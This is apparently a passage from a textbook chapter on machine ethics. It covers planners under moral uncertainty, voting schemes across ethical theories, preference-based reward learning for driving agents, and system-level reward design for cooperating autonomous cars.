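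The main experiment models the case in more detail. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin. On the way to Carla's house, he has a 20% chance of being arrested. If he gets there, he can search for the insulin and leave money. A large sum has a 70% chance of covering the cost. Once he has taken the insulin, Carla has a 10% chance of dying in each step. Kolker and colleagues also split utilitarianism into two theories, one that counts only Hal's wellbeing and one that counts only Carla's.

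| Theories | Recommended plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's wellbeing, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's wellbeing ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's wellbeing ranked first | Steal | 0 |
| Hal's, Carla's and the rule against stealing, equal rank | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's, Carla's and a rule against stealing without compensation | Steal and leave a large sum | 0.147 |

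The planner now recommends stealing unless Carla's wellbeing comes first. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the score of 0.109 probably reflects the outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. Their two questions rule out this explanation because no other plan is better for Hal in expectation. The objection to stealing must therefore be based on the theory that counts Carla's wellbeing, not the one that counts Hal's.

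We can check this against the published probabilities. Hal takes the insulin only if he survives the walk, avoids arrest and survives the search, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. Carla then goes without insulin for 18 steps and has an 85% chance of dying. Multiplying the two gives 0.109. The rule against stealing adds 0.128, for a total of 0.237, and the rule about compensation adds 30% of 0.128, for a total of 0.147. (The paper lists Carla's wellbeing as lower-ranked in the compensation run, but 0.147 is the score for equal ranks.)

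This also explains why the recommendation changed. Waiting scores about 1 in the longer model, because Hal almost certainly dies. Stealing scores much less, mainly because Hal usually dies or is arrested before he can steal anything, and the rule adds to the score only in outcomes where a theft has taken place. If Hal could take the insulin immediately and were sure to survive, the rule would add 1 and the danger to Carla about 0.88. Stealing would then score 1.88 and the planner would recommend waiting, so stealing does better by this measure when it is less likely to save him.

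In two further runs, Kolker and colleagues limited the expected number of steps until Hal had insulin to 18.5, which rules out waiting for the delivery. The planner then chose the plan that was safest for Carla within that limit. The plan's non-acceptability was 0 even with the rule against stealing, because every plan within the limit involved a possible theft and none was better under that rule. The planner that Svegliato and colleagues built for their car would have reported that no moral plan existed.

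Each run took the planner less than a tenth of a second, but the number of ways a plan can turn out may grow exponentially with its length. Kolker and colleagues recommend their method for small problems that need a lot of ethical scrutiny.

### Giving each theory a probability

A designer can give each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, instead of ranking the theories. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria. She may know exactly what the nets would do and still not know whether she is obliged to buy them, because she is unsure how much she owes distant strangers.

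Their default answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option under a theory is the strength of the reasons that the theory gives for choosing it. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, write this as a reward, where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ is the choiceworthiness it assigns:

R(s, a, s′) = Σ Cᵢ · Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

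The burning-room robot averaged over its owner's possible preferences in much the same way, but its designer had already put all the preferences on one scale. Moral theories don't come with a common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman show the problem with a trolley about to hit X people. The agent can do nothing or divert it onto a track with one person. Their version of utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while their version of deontology, an ethics of duties, counts only harm that the agent causes.

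| | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology, multiplied by ten | −10 | 0 |

Suppose there are five people on the track and each theory has a credence of 0.5. Diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −2.5, so the agent diverts. If we multiply the numbers for deontology by ten, diverting is worth −5.5 and doing nothing is still worth −2.5, so the agent does nothing.

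The theory itself has not changed, because multiplying all its numbers by the same positive constant doesn't change which choices are best under it. Only the ratio between its numbers and the other theory's has changed. Neither theory determines that ratio, so a designer who writes −1 or −10 is choosing how much weight one theory gets relative to the other.

### Letting the theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the size of its numbers. They try two voting schemes.

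In Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program and the same budget of votes for each run. On every step, each program spends some of its budget on votes for or against each action. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. By competing with the others, each program learns to vote in the way that gets the best results under its own theory.

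When there is only one decision to make, this scheme ignores the stakes. Neither program gains by saving votes, so both spend them all, and the theory with the higher credence wins however many people are on the track. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how many people the second would threaten, the programs saved some of their votes if the first choice mattered little.

Nash voting also fails to produce a compromise. In another experiment, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing.

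| | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is large, diverting is nearly the best option under both utilitarianism and deontology. But neither theory ranks it first, and Nash voting never chose it, apart from small errors in training.

Variance voting takes the decision about how to vote away from the programs. It measures how widely each theory's values usually vary between actions and divides by that amount. The vote of theory i for action a in state s is

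Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here Qᵢ is the expected total choiceworthiness after the action, μᵢ is its average over all the available actions, and σᵢ is the typical spread around that average in the situations the agent meets. Multiplying a theory's numbers by ten also multiplies σᵢ by ten, so the votes stay the same. In the experiments, variance voting chose the compromise when the credences were similar and increasingly favoured diverting as the number of people at risk rose.

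It has a different flaw. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action with a value of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Neither theory would choose this action, but adding it made the agent more likely to do nothing about the trolley, because it greatly widens the spread of utilitarian values and each person on the track then counts for less of the utilitarian vote.

The next table shows the effect in a simplified version with one decision and five people on the track. The thresholds are calculated from the published values and do not appear in the paper.

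| Method | Credence in utilitarianism needed to divert |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | above 20% |
| The same, with deontology multiplied by ten | above 71% |
| Nash voting | above 50% |
| Variance voting, if other cases have 1 to 10 people at risk | above 57% |
| The same, with the doomsday action | above 89% |
| Variance voting, if other cases have 1 to 100 people at risk | above 93% |

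The last row shows that the other cases an agent meets can matter as much as an extra action. Five people count for a lot if the agent usually meets small accidents, but for little if it also meets disasters. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents on groups of 1 to 10. Variance voting therefore removes the arbitrary scale of each theory but makes the verdict depend on which dilemmas the designer includes in training.

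Removing any action that every theory rejects before counting votes might not work, Ecoffet and Lehman argue, because a third theory with a tiny credence could favour doomsday and so keep that action in. They think some flaw of this kind may be unavoidable. By a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, unless one theory always decides, no voting scheme without chance can meet two reasonable conditions: it never chooses an option if every theory prefers another one, and adding an option never changes its choice between the existing ones. Variance voting meets the first condition, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting meets the second, though they have no proof.

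Voting by chance can avoid the theorem. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. They favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Ecoffet and Lehman had already objected to voting by chance in general. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours shutting down the internet forever. If the agent votes by chance at every step, this theory has about a 63% chance of winning at least once in a thousand steps.

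### How many theories are there?

The outcome of a vote can also depend on how the designer counts theories. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 60% and deontology 40%, each theory's budget equals its credence, and its votes are the square root of its budget. Utilitarianism then wins with 0.77 votes to deontology's 0.63. But if the designer splits deontology into two versions with a credence of 20% each, together they have 0.89 votes and win, although both recommend what deontology recommended before. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

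Hypothetical retrospection has no such protection, because every theory of equal rank can add its own objection. In the two-hour version of Hal's case, waiting scored 0.84 and stealing 1.0. If two stakeholders propose slightly different forms of utilitarianism, and both forms generate an objection whenever Hal dies waiting, the score for waiting doubles to 1.68 and the planner recommends stealing.

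### A lie to the guard

In another experiment, a guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. Under utilitarianism, the lie itself doesn't matter. Under deontology, it is wrong, but much less wrong than pushing the man. Lying without then pushing is therefore pointless under both theories, but an agent that learned each theory's values by ordinary Q-learning often did this.

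The fault is in how Q-learning estimates the future. For theory i, the estimate moves towards

Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

Taking the maximum assumes that theory i will choose the next action. With five people on the track, the utilitarian value of lying is −1, as though the agent were certain to push the man next, and the value of not lying is −5. Utilitarianism therefore votes strongly for the lie and may win. If it does, deontology votes strongly against pushing on the next step, and unless the credence in utilitarianism is high, the agent doesn't push, so it has lied to the guard and the trolley still hits five people.

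Ecoffet and Lehman replace the best next action with a′, the action that the agent as a whole will actually take:

Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

If deontology is going to win the second vote, lying and not lying are both worth −5 under utilitarianism, so utilitarianism has no reason to vote for lying. After this change the agent almost never lied without pushing, and the researchers attribute the few remaining cases to unstable training. A designer who combines the separately learned values of several theories, or several people, could easily make the same mistake.

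The evidence for both voting schemes comes from small grids with one training run per experiment. Where training didn't settle, Ecoffet and Lehman showed the result they judged most representative. They also suggest that a common scale might exist but be hard to find. If so, a designer could ask people what to do in a range of dilemmas and work it out from their answers.

### Learning from two students

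Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that credences could come from a survey of the people affected. Many designers skip the theories and learn a reward directly from people's judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two possible behaviours and say which is better, a program fits a reward that predicts their answers, and the agent learns to maximise that reward.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) tried this on a driving agent in 200 scenarios where a crash was unavoidable. The agent could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Whichever action hit the fewest pedestrians counted as the correct utilitarian answer. The judgements came from two raters recruited from a college population and chosen because they had never studied ethical theory.

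The reward model is a standard one named after Bradley and Terry. It gives each behaviour a score R, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

where σ is the same function as in Brennan and colleagues' formula, so equal scores give a probability of one half. The learned score made up 70% of the agent's reward, and a fixed reward for basic safety made up the rest.

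After training, the agent gave the utilitarian answer in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. Mbrice and colleagues report that in about half of all scenarios it chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties, and that the raters had rewarded this. When they trained the agent on a reward set by the designers instead of human feedback, its accuracy reached 90.3%. They conclude that the agent learned ethics as people practise it, and they ask whether human feedback is suitable for teaching an agent to follow one particular theory.

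Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their study is too small to show what people in general prefer. The agent may not have learned even what these two raters preferred. It did swerve right, but it never swerved left, although left was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios. Neither admiration for self-sacrifice nor reluctance to intervene would explain a difference between left and right. Mbrice and colleagues describe the reward model as overfitting to noise in the preferences, which fits this pattern better than the idea that the agent learned heroism from the raters.

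The comparison between 42.5% and 90.3% is also uneven, because the first figure is the accuracy at the end of training and the second is a peak. With 40 test scenarios, 42.5% is 17 correct answers, but no whole number of correct answers gives 90.3%, so the two figures may not come from the same test. A second experiment used what the paper calls a Kantian framework, under which the correct answer was always to stay on course, so it shows only that the program could learn to give one answer every time.

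### What happens when raters disagree

A model of this kind gives each behaviour one score, even if the raters fall into groups with opposite views. Suppose 60% of raters want a car to hit a barrier and sacrifice its passenger, and 40% want it to stay on course and hit one pedestrian. The model fits best when the barrier scores about 0.4 higher, because σ(0.4) is about 0.6. An agent that maximises this score hits the barrier every time, so the minority's preference has no effect on what it does.

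The same gap of 0.4 could come from raters who all find the choice nearly even and pick the barrier 60% of the time. The model's scores therefore don't show whether the group is divided or undecided, or whether the minority feels much more strongly than the majority. If two raters always disagree about a pair, the model gives both behaviours the same score, and what the car does depends on the rest of the reward or an error in the fit.

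With three options, the result can also depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the car could swerve and hit two pedestrians instead, and the raters rank the options as follows:

- 60% prefer the barrier, then one pedestrian, then two.
- 40% prefer one pedestrian, then two, then the barrier.

If the raters compare every pair equally often, the model ranks the options by how often they win. Hitting the barrier wins 60% of its comparisons. Hitting one pedestrian wins 70%, because it wins 40% of the time against the barrier and every time against hitting two pedestrians. The model therefore scores hitting one pedestrian highest, although most raters would rather hit the barrier. Without the comparisons with hitting two pedestrians, hitting the barrier scores highest. The doomsday action affected variance voting similarly.

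A designer could instead fit a separate reward to each group of raters and treat the group's share of the population as its credence. The designer would then have to choose between voting schemes again, each with its own flaws, but could at least see which group had lost, as with separate totals for Clara and Dan.

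## From one car to the whole traffic system

In the crash dilemmas of the last case, one agent acted and everyone else stayed where they were. In ordinary traffic, drivers react to each other, and most of the harm they do is to delay each other by a few seconds. Suppose an automated car on a slip road can merge into a busy motorway now or wait for a gap. Merging now saves it 10 seconds, but six other cars have to brake and lose 3 seconds each. The car will merge now if its reward includes only its own delay, but it will wait if the reward gives equal weight to the 18 seconds the other cars would lose.

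| Whose time counts | Value of merging now, compared with waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The car alone | 10 | Merge |
| A fleet that owns the car and two of the six | 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 | Merge |
| All seven cars | 10 − 6 × 3 = −8 | Wait |

The last row is an example of system-level framing, in which the designer defines the reward over everyone a decision affects, or over all agents together, instead of one agent. The fleet's reward covers three cars but leaves out 12 of the 18 lost seconds.

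A designer can also count everyone's time but give other people's less weight than the passenger's. If each second that others lose has weight w, merging is worth 10 − 18w, so the car merges only if w is below about 0.56. A car that counts a stranger's second half as much as its passenger's still merges. Like the collision penalty in the hospital corridor, the weight sets an exchange rate, but here it is between one person's time and another's.

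Waiting can be in every driver's interest. Suppose the same seven drivers meet at this slip road every day for a week, and a different one merges each day. If they all push in, each gains 10 seconds once and loses 3 seconds six times, for a net loss of 8 seconds. If they all wait, nobody loses anything. But on any given day, the driver on the slip road saves 10 seconds by pushing in. A driver who asks what would happen if everyone pushed in, a test known as universalisation, will choose to wait.

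### Two careful cars can still collide

Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics*, argued that most writing about the ethics of self-driving cars considered one vehicle at a time and so missed how the vehicles would affect each other. In their example, car A is trying to leave a highway where car B is trying to join it. The two are exactly side by side, with heavy traffic in front and behind, and each needs the space the other occupies.

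The cars get stuck if both yield and crash if both go. A rule giving one car priority would solve this only if both cars followed it, and they may come from rival companies. Car A also has a human driver who is supposed to supervise it and may take over at any moment. Borenstein and colleagues point out that traffic is just an obstacle for a single car, but that some characteristics of traffic belong to the group as a whole.

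The Online Ethics Center's *Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles*, a teaching page based partly on their article, has another example. A self-driving car with a green arrow is about to turn right when a pedestrian tries to cross without a walk signal. The car hesitates, the pedestrian crosses, and a human driver runs into the back of the car. According to the page's commentary, the car behaved as it should have, and the other driver and the pedestrian were at fault. If the reward judged only the car's behavior, its designer would have nothing to correct. A designer considering the whole junction might still change how the car signals that it is about to stop, since other drivers expect cars to move on green.

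Borenstein and colleagues consider three remedies and find problems with all of them:

- Common safety standards would make cars more predictable, but competing manufacturers are unlikely to agree on them voluntarily, and cars with different weights and brakes may need different rules.
- Cars could communicate with each other, but someone would have to decide what they broadcast and which one gives way, and the connection would give hackers a way in.
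- A central controller could send cars through a junction faster, but the junction would need a backup for when the controller failed. The controller might also give cars priority over pedestrians.

The main point of these arguments is that two cars with sensible rewards can produce a result that neither reward favours, so testing each car alone cannot show that the two are safe together. The arguments rest on imagined scenarios, and some of the difficulties are ordinary engineering problems, but the main point does not depend on these details.

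### A good car for other people to buy

Car buyers may not want a reward that counts everyone equally. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans about cars that have to choose between their passengers and pedestrians. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

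People approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but were less willing to buy one. Another survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member, and to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In a further survey, 267 participants divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people typically got 50 points as a moral choice and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

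As with the seven drivers at the slip road, everyone wants the others to give way. A government could require all self-driving cars to minimise casualties, but participants mostly opposed this. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the rule could therefore lead to more deaths, because it might delay the adoption of cars that are safer in every other way. As an invented example, suppose self-driving cars prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the rule would prevent five more. A two-day delay in adoption would lead to about five more deaths, cancelling a year of the rule's benefit.

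The surveys measured what people said about cars that did not yet exist, in dilemmas where the outcomes were known for certain. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that opinions at the start of a public debate may not last. Their results show a gap between what people endorse and what they would choose for themselves, but the results are a poor basis for predicting sales.

A promise to put passengers first must also specify which passengers it covers. In 2016, a manager at Mercedes-Benz said that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should save the one inside. The company later retracted this, explaining that German law does not permit a decision in favour of one person over another. Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, examined what such a policy would require if two of the company's cars met.

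In their example, the two cars approach four pedestrians in the middle of a highway from opposite directions, and neither can stop in time. Each car can pull left, drive straight, or pull right into a bus. Pulling right would certainly kill the car's own passengers, so the policy forbids it. If both cars pull left or both drive straight, they miss each other but kill the pedestrians. If one pulls left and the other drives straight, they collide head-on, and the passengers of both cars die.

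If the policy binds each car separately, it forbids only actions that are guaranteed to kill that car's passengers. Each car may pull left, because whether that causes a collision depends on the other car. Two cars that both prioritize their own passengers may therefore collide and kill all the passengers. If the policy binds the two cars jointly, they have to avoid the collision, and the pedestrians die.

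Naumov and Yew think the manager meant the policy to apply to each car separately. If it covered the whole fleet, they argue, a car might sacrifice its own passenger to save two passengers in another Mercedes, which seems to contradict the promise. The fleet's reward at the slip road would similarly lead a car to delay its own customer whenever this saved more time for the fleet's other customers, and it would still give no weight to strangers' time.

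### Writing down who counts

Nashed and colleagues made the moral community an explicit part of the planner. They define it as the set of agents whose welfare a system has to consider when it acts. For each member, the designer lists the states that member could be in and the value of each state. Some versions also need the probability that the car's action will move the member from one state to another.

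A designer who doesn't list everyone the planner affects still chooses a moral community implicitly. For example, a duty to tell the truth covers only those who can communicate. A duty to keep in lane protects other motorists but may do little for cyclists, pedestrians or road workers. Nashed and colleagues argue that developers are less likely to forget a group if they have to write such a list.

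They wrote three limits on a policy, each with a tolerance, τ:

- Act utilitarianism: the action must give the community a total value within τ of the highest total available.
- The Golden Rule: no action may reduce the expected value of any one member by more than τ.
- The veil of ignorance: the car's value in a situation may not differ by more than τ from another member's value in the same situation, ignoring certain facts about who is who, such as which of them has the right of way.

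The test used a road where two lanes narrow to one. A car in the lane with the right of way can either continue or let in a car from the other lane, and every car loses 1 point for each step before it reaches the single lane. With no ethical limit, the car always continues. The table shows how the policy depends on τ.

| Limit | Always lets the other car in | Depends on the situation | Always continues | No policy meets the limit |
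|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | below 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | from 3.8 | never |
| Golden Rule | never | below 0.48 | from 0.48 | never |
| Golden Rule, with a risk of accidents | never | never | from 0.5 | below 0.5 |

The tolerances in different rows are not directly comparable, because the utilitarian one applies to a total and the other to each person. The utilitarian limit always allows some policy, since one of the available actions must have the highest total, however bad that total is. The Golden Rule can forbid every policy, as it does here when every action puts someone at too much risk. Nashed and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it makes developers ask whether an automated system is the right solution. The veil of ignorance was stricter still and allowed no policy unless τ was at least 1.5.

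The planner needs a model of how its choices affect the members of the community, as well as a list of them. The researchers tested this by keeping everyone on the list but replacing the model's predictions of how the car affects others with ones that treated every effect as equally likely. Without information about those effects, the car always continued, whatever the tolerance, under both act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule.

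Such information takes many calculations to produce, and their number grows with the number of members, the states each can be in and the actions available. The experiments took less than a second with four members and about 100 states each, but a city has many thousands of road users with different aims. Nashed and colleagues suggest that designers might simplify the models or shrink the community to save time, but warn that either could make the car behave worse.

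### Training cars to make room

A learning agent can pick up some of these effects by experience. Several researchers have trained cars with a reward based on social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to others' interests. It takes the form of an angle, φ:

R = r · cos φ + r′ · sin φ

Here r is the agent's own reward and r′ is the reward of the others. At 0° the agent counts only its own reward, at 45° it counts both equally, and at 90° it counts only the others' reward. *RACE-SM* (2024), which uses this range of angles to train a car to merge from a slip road, traces the idea to a ring-shaped diagram by Griesinger and colleagues.

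In the merge example, r is 10 and r′ is −18, so the car merges if φ is below about 29°, which is the same threshold as a weight of 0.56. But the designer could define r′ as the average effect on the other drivers instead of the total. Then r′ would be −3, and the car would merge at any angle up to about 73°. The threshold would still be 73° if the merge delayed six hundred drivers by 3 seconds each, so an agent that looks quite altruistic on this scale could delay any number of people.

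Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, tested how the scope of the reward changes driving. In their simulation, a car has to join a highway from a ramp, and it can do so safely only if several automated cars on the highway work together to make a gap. The researchers trained the automated cars with three rewards and tested them in 3,000 episodes, with either an automated or a human-driven car on the ramp. (A standard model of driving behaviour controlled the "human" cars.)

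| Whose interests the reward counts | Automated car on the ramp | Human-driven car on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| The car itself | Fails in more than half of its attempts | Usually fails |
| The car and other automated cars | Almost always merges | Usually fails |
| All of these and human drivers | Almost always merges | Usually merges |

With a fleet's reward (middle row), the automated cars learned to cooperate well, but only for each other's benefit. The human driver was hardly better off than among selfish cars.

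*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) compared one altruistic car with a group of them. Four automated cars drove among 20 human-driven ones. The human driver on the ramp failed to merge in 74.4% of episodes when only the best-placed automated car was altruistic, but in 12.2% when all four were. The average distance travelled rose from 268.5 to 334.4 metres.

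Much of the improvement came from avoiding crashes. Cars in the simulation could not stop, so a driver who failed to merge hit a barrier at the end of the ramp. The researchers also designed the road so that one altruistic car could not open a gap alone. The experiment therefore shows that cars can learn to cooperate when they have to, but it does not measure how often real roads require cooperation.

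The reward also had a separate bonus for a successful merge, which had about ten times as much influence as its other parts. The cars were therefore mainly learning to get someone onto the highway, rather than to weigh that driver's time against everyone else's. In the example at the start of this case, a large bonus for merging would cancel out the 8 seconds that drivers lose overall because of the merge.

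In both papers, cars that were neither completely selfish nor completely selfless produced the best results. Strongly altruistic cars slowed and blocked the traffic behind them for longer than necessary. Less altruistic ones braked briefly to make a gap, then accelerated past the merging car. Toghi and colleagues had predicted that too much altruism would also interfere with learning basic driving skills.

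The researchers judged each setting by how many episodes ended in a crash or a failed merge, which are bad for the group. They found that a reward with some self-interest produced better results for the group than one without. This does not imply that cars have a right to be a little selfish, because the settings were judged by their effect on the group. A designer who wants what is best for everyone may therefore have to train the agent on a different objective.

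The altruism in these experiments came from the automated cars alone. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021), a companion paper, explains that a planner cannot rely on human drivers to give way, because any one of them has a large chance of being purely selfish. Toghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated drivers were cautious and limited, and that other drivers might respond differently.

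In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, which included several American universities, ran a larger test on a real road. It put 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which drivers waste fuel by braking and accelerating for no visible reason. During training, the reward penalised the fuel used by the human drivers behind the controlled car as well as the car's own, because the car could otherwise save fuel by making them use more. In simulations of the heaviest traffic, controlling fewer than 5% of the cars reduced everyone's fuel use by up to 20%. In 2025, the researchers reported that, according to an energy model, drivers who closely followed the controlled cars on the highway also seemed to use less fuel.

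### Which car caused what?

When agents learn from a reward for the whole system, one can be rewarded for a harmful action because another did something helpful. Suppose two automated cars share a reward equal to the total time saved by everyone on the road. One pushes in at a slip road, which adds 8 seconds to the total travel time. Further along, the other lets a queue out of a side street, which saves 12 seconds. Both cars receive a reward of 4, so the first learns to push in.

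Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as the number of agents grows. Suppose the other cars' behaviour makes the total vary by about 100 seconds from trip to trip. A car that compares its average reward for pushing in with its average for waiting would need about 1,250 trips of each kind before the 8-second difference was twice the typical error.

Difference rewards are one solution, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000. Each agent receives the total for everyone minus what the total would have been if that agent had done something else:

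Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

Agent i's reward is G − G₋ᵢ, where G is the actual total and G₋ᵢ is the total with agent i's action replaced by a default, such as waiting. The first car's reward is 4 − 12 = −8, and the second's is 4 − (−8) = 12, so each reward now reflects what that car contributed. Because G₋ᵢ does not depend on what agent i actually does, any action that raises the agent's reward raises the total by the same amount.

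To calculate a difference reward, the designer has to work out what would have happened if the car had acted differently. This is fairly easy in a simulator, which can run the same minute again with one car waiting, but a car on a real road would need a good model of everyone else. Difference rewards also give little guidance when agents have to act together. Suppose a gap opens only if four cars all make room, and a successful merge is worth 1. If only two make room, the total is 0, and it would still be 0 if either had not made room. Both cars therefore get 0 for helping and have no reason to continue. If all four make room, each gets 1, because the merge would have failed without that car.

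Toghi and colleagues mention a related method, COMA ("counterfactual multi-agent"), which uses the actions of all the agents and the full state of the road during training. Their own method requires less information because each car calculates its reward from what it can observe. The program trains one car at a time while the others keep their current policies, which makes it easier to connect any change in the results with the car that is learning.

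Their reward also gives less weight to human drivers who are further away. This helps a car learn, because a car mostly affects the cars near it, but it can change a moral decision. Suppose the six drivers at the slip road are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 metres away. The nearest counts fully, the next counts half, the third a third, and so on. Their 18 lost seconds then count as only 7.35, so merging is worth 2.65 and the car pushes in, even though drivers at the back of the queue lose as much time as those at the front.

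### A long delay for one person

A reward based on total delay has a well-known moral problem. Suppose a controller can save 120 drivers 3 seconds each by holding one car on a ramp for five minutes. The drivers save 360 seconds in total and the person on the ramp loses 300, so the controller holds the car. Yet none of the 120 drivers would notice the difference, and the person on the ramp might miss a train.

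John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. One person may reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but here some people lose and others gain. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a football match that many people are watching. Scanlon argued that we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is as serious as his.

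Defenders of the total can reply that if the controller holds a different car each time, someone who waits today will probably save time on other days, as the seven drivers did by letting each other through. This reply fails for someone who lives beside the ramp and uses it every morning. The size of the harm also matters, since no number of shorter journeys would make up for a fatal crash.

The experiments by Toghi and colleagues leave this question open. The researchers accept that altruistic cars slow the traffic behind them, and say that this affects only a limited group and that both human-driven and automated cars travelled further on average than they did among selfish cars. But the average for all human-driven cars could rise even if the few directly behind the gap travelled less far.

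One way to protect them is to set a limit for each person, as Nashed and colleagues do with their Golden Rule limit. A one-minute limit on delay would stop the controller from holding the car for five minutes. By itself, however, it would permit a merge that saved 10 seconds by delaying 600 drivers by 3 seconds each, which adds up to half an hour. A designer could avoid both results by maximising the total among the policies that respect the limit.

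The period the limit covers also matters. If the limit applies to each ramp separately, a driver who passes twenty ramps could lose up to a minute at every one. To prevent this, the planner's state has to include how long each driver has already waited, which means tracking people from ramp to ramp.

The designer could also give extra weight to larger losses, for example by squaring each delay before adding them up. The five-minute delay then counts as 90,000 and the 120 delays of 3 seconds as only 1,080 altogether, so the controller lets the car go. But squaring also changes the decision at the slip road. If the car waits, its 10-second delay counts as 100. If it merges, the other six delays count as 54 altogether. The car should therefore merge, although this adds more delay overall. If each delay were raised to any power below about 1.49 instead of squared, the car should wait.

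Philosophers who give priority to the worse off usually mean people whose lives are going badly, not people who lose the most from a single decision. A planner that measures only the length of delays cannot distinguish a commuter who is slightly late from a worker about to lose a job for being late again. Giving extra weight to long delays protects the worker only if the worker also has the longest delay.

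### Who is inside the system?

Even a reward for "everyone" leaves some people out. Suppose four pedestrians are waiting to cross near the slip road, and the merging car slows the traffic enough to save them 5 seconds each. Merging was worth −8 for the seven cars, but counting the pedestrians makes it worth −8 + 20 = 12, so the car should merge instead of waiting.

Whether the reward counts vehicles or people can matter as much as the boundary. A reward that counts vehicles treats a bus the same as a car. If one of the six vehicles is a bus carrying 40 people and the others carry one person each, the merge delays 45 people by 3 seconds each, or 135 seconds in total. If the reward counts people, the car should merge only if the weight on others' time is below about 0.07.

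Nashed and colleagues write that a moral community for roads could include cyclists, pedestrians, road workers, emergency vehicles and even businesses that depend on the roads. For simplicity, their experiments include only motorists. According to *RACE-SM*, Crosato and colleagues used social value orientation to vary how automated cars treat pedestrians.

A decision can also affect people who take no part in it. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, found the same gap in research on fair algorithms, which mostly represents only the people a system decides about and rarely includes others who bear the consequences, such as the dependents of someone eligible for parole.

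Over time, a faster road attracts drivers who would otherwise have taken a train, chosen another route or stayed at home, which transport planners call induced traffic. Suppose a new controller saves 1,000 drivers 20 seconds each per day, but the road then attracts 50 more cars, which slow everyone down by 15 seconds. A simulation with a fixed number of cars would show a saving of 20,000 seconds a day, but the original drivers actually save 5,000. The new drivers presumably benefit too, while people who live beside the road get more noise and fumes. A designer has to decide which of these effects to count before anyone can say whether the controller is an improvement.

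Borenstein and colleagues also use "system level" in a second, broader sense that covers manufacturers, regulators and the public as well as the vehicles on a road. They ask whether better railways might be a more practical way to improve transport than large numbers of self-driving cars. Japan's Shinkansen trains, for example, had run for fifty years by 2014 without a reported fatal accident. A reward for all road traffic could never lead a planner to choose a railway, even if it counted every passenger, pedestrian and resident correctly, because the planner can only choose among the things a car can do.

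Nashed and colleagues do not think AI researchers can settle these boundaries alone. They recommend meeting with the people a system would affect, with help from social scientists where needed, to find out who has a stake in a decision and what they value. They doubt online surveys could replace these meetings, because answers to general dilemmas are not specific enough to the place where a system will operate.

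## Language-model agents in cooperation games

Unlike the planners in the earlier cases, which compare numbers, an agent built on a language model chooses an action by writing text. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). To turn it into an agent, a developer describes a situation and the available actions in a prompt and treats the model's reply as its choice. In MDP terms, the prompt is the state, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to its possible replies.

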